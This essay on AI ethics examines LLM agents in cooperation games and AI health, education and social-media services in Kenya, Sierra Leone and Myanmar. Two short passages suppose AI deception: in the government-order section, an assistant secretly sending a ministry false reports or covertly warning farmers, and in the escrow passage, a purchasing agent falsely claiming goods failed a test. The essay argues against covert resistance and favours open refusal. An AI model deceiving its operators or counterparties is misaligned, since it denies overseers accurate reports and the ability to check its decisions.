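Repeated dealings produced a good deal of cooperation without any enforcer, so assurance doesn't always need a sovereign. A roaster that returns to the same cooperative every harvest has a reason to keep its word. But cooperation was much lower when partners kept changing, even though players could see how each partner had behaved before. Changing partners is closer to the situation in the large populations Nagel had in mind, and the result fits his view that voluntary arrangements don't work well among many strangers. Contracts and mediators, the two most successful arrangements, don't count against him, since the experimenters' software made sure that both worked as intended.

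*CoopEval* also bears on the worry about undercutting. Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most. When no arrangement rewarded cooperation, the more cooperative models disappeared. With contracts, a mediator or repeated games, the same pressure raised cooperation to between 90 and 100 percent. The comparison with the roaster is loose, because the games had no customers who might prefer a firm that pays growers well.

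Hobbes expected a sovereign to provide assurance by punishing people who broke the rules. Researchers have tested whether punishment works on AI agents, using a game in which players pay into a shared fund. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but any one player could earn more by contributing nothing.

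Before each round, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B nearly always chose the first group and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. Copies of o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, chose it only 28 percent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people had mostly punished. Because the agents chose their own group, the results don't show whether rewards and punishments caused the cooperation or whether more cooperative models were just more likely to choose the group that allowed them.

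*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared games with and without a punishment stage. In human experiments, punishment raised final-round contributions by roughly 12 tokens. It produced no gain among the AI agents, regardless of model size, and punished agents showed almost no tendency to retaliate in the next round.

Research on cooperation among such agents is recent, and its results have changed as the models have. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues had agents share a limited resource in a simulation called GovSim. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models often used up the resource despite good intentions. By 2025, models trained to reason were often the ones that failed to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, recent models, whether or not they were trained to reason, behaved selfishly almost every time unless an arrangement gave them a reason not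 to.

None of this proves or refutes the Hobbesian premise, which is about people. Nagel's version concerns people who sincerely want justice but can't rely on one another, while the agents in most of these experiments were told to maximize their own profit or points. A fairer test would be to tell several agents to pay growers a living income if they could, and then see whether they agree on a price and keep to it. The finding on punishment also has limited practical importance, because a court would take money from the roaster, not its software. The roaster can respond by changing its agent's instructions, even if the agent itself would have ignored the penalty.

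The experiments are more useful as advice about the coffee, since they suggest that the cooperative shouldn't spend money on special drying just because an agent has promised $3.60. The roaster could solve this by paying the $36,000 into an escrow account, where a bank in a country with working courts would hold it until the coffee arrived. An independent inspector would have to confirm the delivery, because otherwise the agent could claim that the coffee had failed a test. This would cost the roaster fees and some interest, and an honest agent would have little reason to object. But escrow secures only the price the two sides have agreed on, whether that is $3.60 or $3.10.

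## AI services in countries with weak regulators

An AI agent that buys coffee abroad can harm the people it bargains with. When a company offers an AI service in a country with weak institutions, the service can also harm its users and their neighbors.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an AI assistant on a messaging app and tells it to discuss only the chain's products. A mother asks which cough syrup to give her two-year-old son and mentions that he is breathing very fast. That can be a sign of pneumonia, which syrup won't cure.

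In a country with good health institutions, the chain can give such narrow instructions partly because other people are looking after the boy. Licensing puts a trained pharmacist in the shop. Malpractice law lets the mother sue over harmful advice, so the chain has a reason to be careful. A complaints body can notice that forty parents have received the same bad advice. If the mother isn't satisfied, she can call a nurse or go to another pharmacy. Without these protections, the same instructions may leave her with a bottle of syrup and no idea that the boy is seriously ill.

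Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers part of this problem. Whatever a business has instructed, Claude should give basic safety information when a life is at risk, which would help this mother. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, but that is useful only if other help is available.

### An AI safety net in Nairobi clinics

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, which runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult. As an officer types notes, OpenAI's model GPT-4o checks them in the background. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red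 pop-up requires the officer to read a warning before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know which officers had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other officers' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

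A later trial was more independent and mainly measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or an officer had missed a diagnosis.

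Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and between clinics, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of officers who used it.

The two results are compatible. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks even if the officer makes a mistake, so fewer mistakes may not produce many more recoveries. Reviewers in both studies judged care from written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Its results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to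 one more.

It could also have missed rare but important successes. In one case, a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart (Michigan Public, 2026). She credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, and says he would otherwise have just gone home.

### A mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone abolished school fees in 2018 and enrollment surged, but the country has too few qualified teachers, especially in rural areas. Google DeepMind announced a trial in which students learned mathematics with the company's Gemini model (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). The full report, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covers 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported schools.

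The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini for two of their four weekly mathematics lessons over eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini was set up to ask guiding questions, and only about 2 percent of its messages gave a solution directly.

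An outside firm wrote and scored the tests. Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly twice that estimate.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. By Google's estimate, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. Grade 8 students gained about 0.35, but grade 7 students did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. The grade 7 result needs confirmation because only 16 of the classrooms were in that grade.

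Google acknowledges that educational technology often widens gaps between students and says it wants to do the opposite. A school system with enough teachers could give the weaker students extra lessons. Without those lessons, nobody corrects the inequality that the Gemini tutor adds, whereas Rawls expected tax systems to correct the effects of private bequests. A higher average therefore isn't enough to show that the service is fair. But keeping Gemini out of the schools would stop the gap from widening only by making the stronger students learn less. It would be better to find out what the weaker students need. Google suspects that low motivation and difficulties with reading and with computers are holding them back.

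### Facebook in Myanmar

Local ethics committees approved both trials, and researchers followed the results closely. Facebook grew in Myanmar with far less supervision. In 2018 it had about 20 million users there, roughly equal to the country's total number of internet users, but no local office or staff. Its News Feed used an algorithm to choose and rank the posts each person saw. According to *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the nonprofit consultancy BSR, most phones came with the app already installed. Some shop owners set up customers' accounts for them, and a few later used the passwords for extortion.

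People also used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission found enough evidence for courts to investigate senior generals for genocide against the Rohingya. The mission said Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate and called the company's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook couldn't give the mission figures on how much hate speech had spread in Myanmar.

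The extent of the platform's contribution to the violence is uncertain. In March 2018 the mission's chairman said that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In its written report that September, the mission was more cautious and called for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence. It identified the army as the main perpetrator and said that the authorities had fostered a climate in which hate speech thrived. Neither the mission nor BSR measured what the ranking algorithm added to what people would have seen anyway.

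The evidence of neglect is much clearer. Local organizations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018) is about posts calling for the killing of a human rights worker. If the UN had trouble getting an answer, a villager who was the subject of a false rumor had little hope of getting one.

BSR found that Facebook and its rules relied on assumptions, including freedom of speech and the rule of law, that didn't hold in Myanmar. Local people told BSR's consultants that the rules were mostly adequate but Facebook didn't enforce them well. Honest police and independent courts might have dealt with a man who used a post to organize a mob even if Facebook didn't, but officials in Myanmar were more likely to prosecute his critics.

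### Whether the provider must supply the missing safeguards

The UN Guiding Principles require a company to avoid harming people, and a company can't avoid harms it never hears about. The pharmacy chain therefore probably can't leave complaints and inspections entirely to the government, even though the Principles don't require companies to take over the state's work. Facebook, for example, needed people who could read Burmese to know what was spreading on its site.

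A provider therefore owes its users the safeguards that its own service makes necessary. For the pharmacy chain, these might include an assistant that recognizes danger signs and can give the location of the nearest clinic, a pharmacist who reads a sample of its conversations every week, and a phone number for parents who think the assistant gave bad advice. The chain doesn't owe the district a hospital. If the government can't provide one, Goodin's residual responsibility falls on everyone able to help, and the chain is only one of them.

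In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, research oversight substituted for missing regulation. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool fell outside its scope. Other bodies approved the research, including an ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission. Researchers called patients 3 and 14 days after their visits. They had to report every death or hospitalization within 48 hours to an independent safety board, which could recommend stopping the trial. The board learned of 33 such events, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool.

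The physicians' panel also checked 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. An officer who notices a bad alert can ignore it, which is a good reason to keep a licensed person in charge, but this safeguard depends on the officer's judgment. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72 percent of cases, presumably because they often disregarded good advice.

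Most of these protections were part of the trial, so a clinic that buys a similar tool next year won't automatically get a safety board or researchers to call its patients. Although Agweyu and colleagues found no sign of harm, they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. A provider that uses their results to sell its product should therefore keep checking for rare harms, for instance by having local doctors review a sample of alerts every month.

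Supplying safeguards also means adapting the service to local conditions. Penda's first versions set off red alerts whenever a medical history was incomplete, and officers would have had to drastically change how they worked to act on all of them. The company relaxed that threshold and stopped the tool from calling for tests its clinics didn't have. In the first month, officers with the tool resolved only slightly more of the serious problems it found than officers who couldn't see the alerts. Those with the tool improved after Penda coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. A foreign developer that only sold access to its model would have known little of this, so it should make sure a local partner can do this work before relying on that partner to protect patients.

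Local volunteers can't be expected to do the job for free. A volunteer in Myanmar told BSR that it sometimes felt "as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us" without the resources to do it.

### Whether to withhold the service

A provider that can't supply every safeguard could stay out of the country. That would spare people its mistakes, but they might be worse off without the service.

Suppose 50 of the people who message a health assistant in a month need a hospital, and the assistant correctly sends 30 of them there. The assistant does a lot of good in a country where only 10 would have gone without it, but serious harm in a country where 45 would have gone and people trust it instead of a doctor. A safety standard suited to the second country could therefore lead to deaths in the first. Even in the first country, some people may be harmed if the assistant reassures a few of the 10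 who would otherwise have gone to the hospital. Their complaint is still valid even though others benefit, and the provider has to keep reducing the number of people harmed this way.

A provider has to find out what people would have done without its service and compare the service with that. Kenyan patients already had clinical officers, who worked under Penda's system of audits and reviews. AI Consult improved the officers' records without clearly improving patients' recovery, at a cost of about four cents a patient. These results are a decent reason to offer the tool, but they don't show that withholding it would be a disaster. It might do more good in clinics with weaker supervision, as Agweyu and colleagues suggest, but it could also do more harm there, because fewer people would notice its mistakes. Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* likewise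 describes AI as a possible bridge to better care, but questions whether people are being honest about how far there is still to go.

"Better than nothing" is also too easy a standard. It would excuse almost any service to people with no alternative, just as the coffee buyer could say that $3.10 was better than the trader's $3.00. A provider should also compare its service with the one it could offer at a reasonable extra cost. Facebook did badly by that test. Writing for the company in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) agreed that it hadn't done enough before that year. It had since hired 99 people to review posts in Myanmar's languages, or about one for every 200,000 users. In late 2017 Facebook itself had found only 13 percent of the hate speech it acted on there, and had relied on other people's reports for the rest. By the third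 quarter of 2018 it was finding 63 percent itself. These figures don't include hate speech that nobody caught, but they show that the company could have acted much sooner and done much more.

Myanmar also shows why users' wishes aren't enough to decide the matter. Many people there valued Facebook, which had introduced millions to ideas about democracy and human rights. One person told BSR that "we desperately want Facebook to succeed in Myanmar", while another wondered whether the country was ready for it. But a Rohingya family that had never used Facebook could still suffer from what others read there. A Facebook user can't accept the risk of mob violence on a neighbor's behalf in the way that a patient can accept the risk of bad advice from a health assistant.

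The case for withholding is therefore strongest when a service puts outsiders in danger and the provider can't detect or limit the harm. Even then, the provider can often withhold only part of the service. Facebook didn't offer Marketplace in Myanmar, so it was already choosing which features to offer in each country. It could have kept private messages and delayed a ranked feed until it had enough people to monitor what the feed promoted. Rumors also spread through private messages, so some danger would have remained, but the company wouldn't have been choosing which posts strangers saw.

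### When the government gives the order

In the cases so far, an institution was missing or too weak to protect people. A different problem arises when a strong government uses its power against them. Suppose an efficient agriculture ministry pays a foreign company for an AI assistant that answers farmers' questions about subsidies. The ministry then orders it to report any farmer who asks about a banned farmers' union.

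Even Nagel's view rules out helping with this, since freedom of speech is among the basic rights that he thinks hold across borders. Obeying the law is no excuse either, because here the law itself threatens the farmers. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not facilitate illegal actions against users, but that rule alone wouldn't cover an order that local law permits. Claude would have to rely on the constitution's broader principles to refuse such an order.

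Myanmar had many laws that could support such orders. One allowed up to three years in prison for "defaming" or "disturbing" someone over a telecommunications network. A 2018 amendment to the drug laws required telecom companies to let the authorities inspect and copy records related to a crime. BSR reports at least 61 prosecutions for online speech in the year to May 2017.

Some orders are legitimate. If an independent judge asks for the messages of one official accused of stealing subsidies, and the official can contest the request, the company should normally hand them over. Censorship orders are harder to judge. If the ministry forbids the assistant to discuss the union, the assistant could keep explaining subsidies as long as it tells farmers that it can't discuss some subjects. They would lose some information but know to look for it elsewhere. The assistant should refuse to report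 farmers or to tell them falsely that the union has dissolved, because either would use a service they rely on against them.

The assistant might also resist in secret, by sending the ministry false reports or quietly warning farmers. This is risky even when lives are at stake, because an AI system can rarely check who is giving it orders or what they are for. Someone could trick it into protecting a criminal from a fair investigation. If the assistant refuses openly, the company, the courts and the public can examine the decision. Open refusal may not save the farmers, though, since the ministry could replace the assistant with one that complies.

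For this reason, a company has to put much of the protection in place before an order arrives, because it can't hand over names it never collected. Penda's system removed patients' names, contact details and identification numbers before the model processed their notes, and a subsidy assistant could do the same for most questions. If the ministry made reporting a condition of staying in the country, the company should leave. The farmers would lose useful advice, but if the assistant stayed, every question they asked could put them in danger.

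Good safeguards can also give a government more power over a provider. Most of the people BSR consulted wanted Facebook to put staff in Myanmar, because local staff would understand the country better. Others feared that the government could threaten the staff or seize equipment to get data or force Facebook to remove posts. In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 military individuals and organizations, and BSR wasn't sure Facebook could have done so with employees in the country. One compromise is to hire people who know the country and base them in a safer one nearby, although this makes it harder for them to hear from villagers.

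### Whether a foreign company has the authority

When Facebook banned Myanmar's generals, it removed some of the country's most powerful people from the site where most internet users there got their news. Few people outside Myanmar objected, but nobody in Myanmar had elected Facebook or could vote it out. Critics can say the same of a company that decides which medical advice Kenyans see or how children in Sierra Leone learn fractions. They can object that a foreign company doing the work of a weak state rules people without any right to, even if it means well. The company may also make it easier for the state to go on neglecting that work.

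The best reply is that nobody needs authority to stop their own product from hurting people. A car maker that fixes its brakes isn't governing drivers. Facebook was already deciding what millions of people in Myanmar saw, because its algorithm ranked their posts. Hiring people who could read those posts made it more careful with power it would have had even if it did nothing.

This reply applies only to the provider's own service, and it gets weaker as the company does more. Facebook had good grounds to remove posts that called for violence, but it would have had much less right to decide which party's policies were true. A pharmacy chain has no right to write a country's rules on who may prescribe drugs.

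Even within its own service, a company can reduce the problem by using standards it didn't invent. In its detailed findings, reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*, the UN mission advises platforms to base content decisions on international human rights law. That law leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but it gives a user whose post is removed something to appeal to besides the company's own preferences.

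Local consent helps too. The Sierra Leone trial had permission from the education ministry, the country's ethics committee, parents, teachers and students. In Kenya, local researchers and clinicians helped design the trial, and local physicians judged the results. A government's consent means less when the government is the danger, as in Myanmar. There, a company would have to listen to the people most at risk.

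None of this gives the company the authority of an elected government. The company also still judges its own conduct more than it should. Facebook paid for BSR's review, although the consultants kept editorial control. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the review "anodyne" and disputed news stories that treated it as an admission of guilt.

A provider should treat its role as temporary and help public bodies take over where they can do so fairly. Kenya's regulator could start by extending its oversight to tools like AI Consult. A company that lobbied against this oversight could no longer claim that it was checking its own product only because nobody else would.
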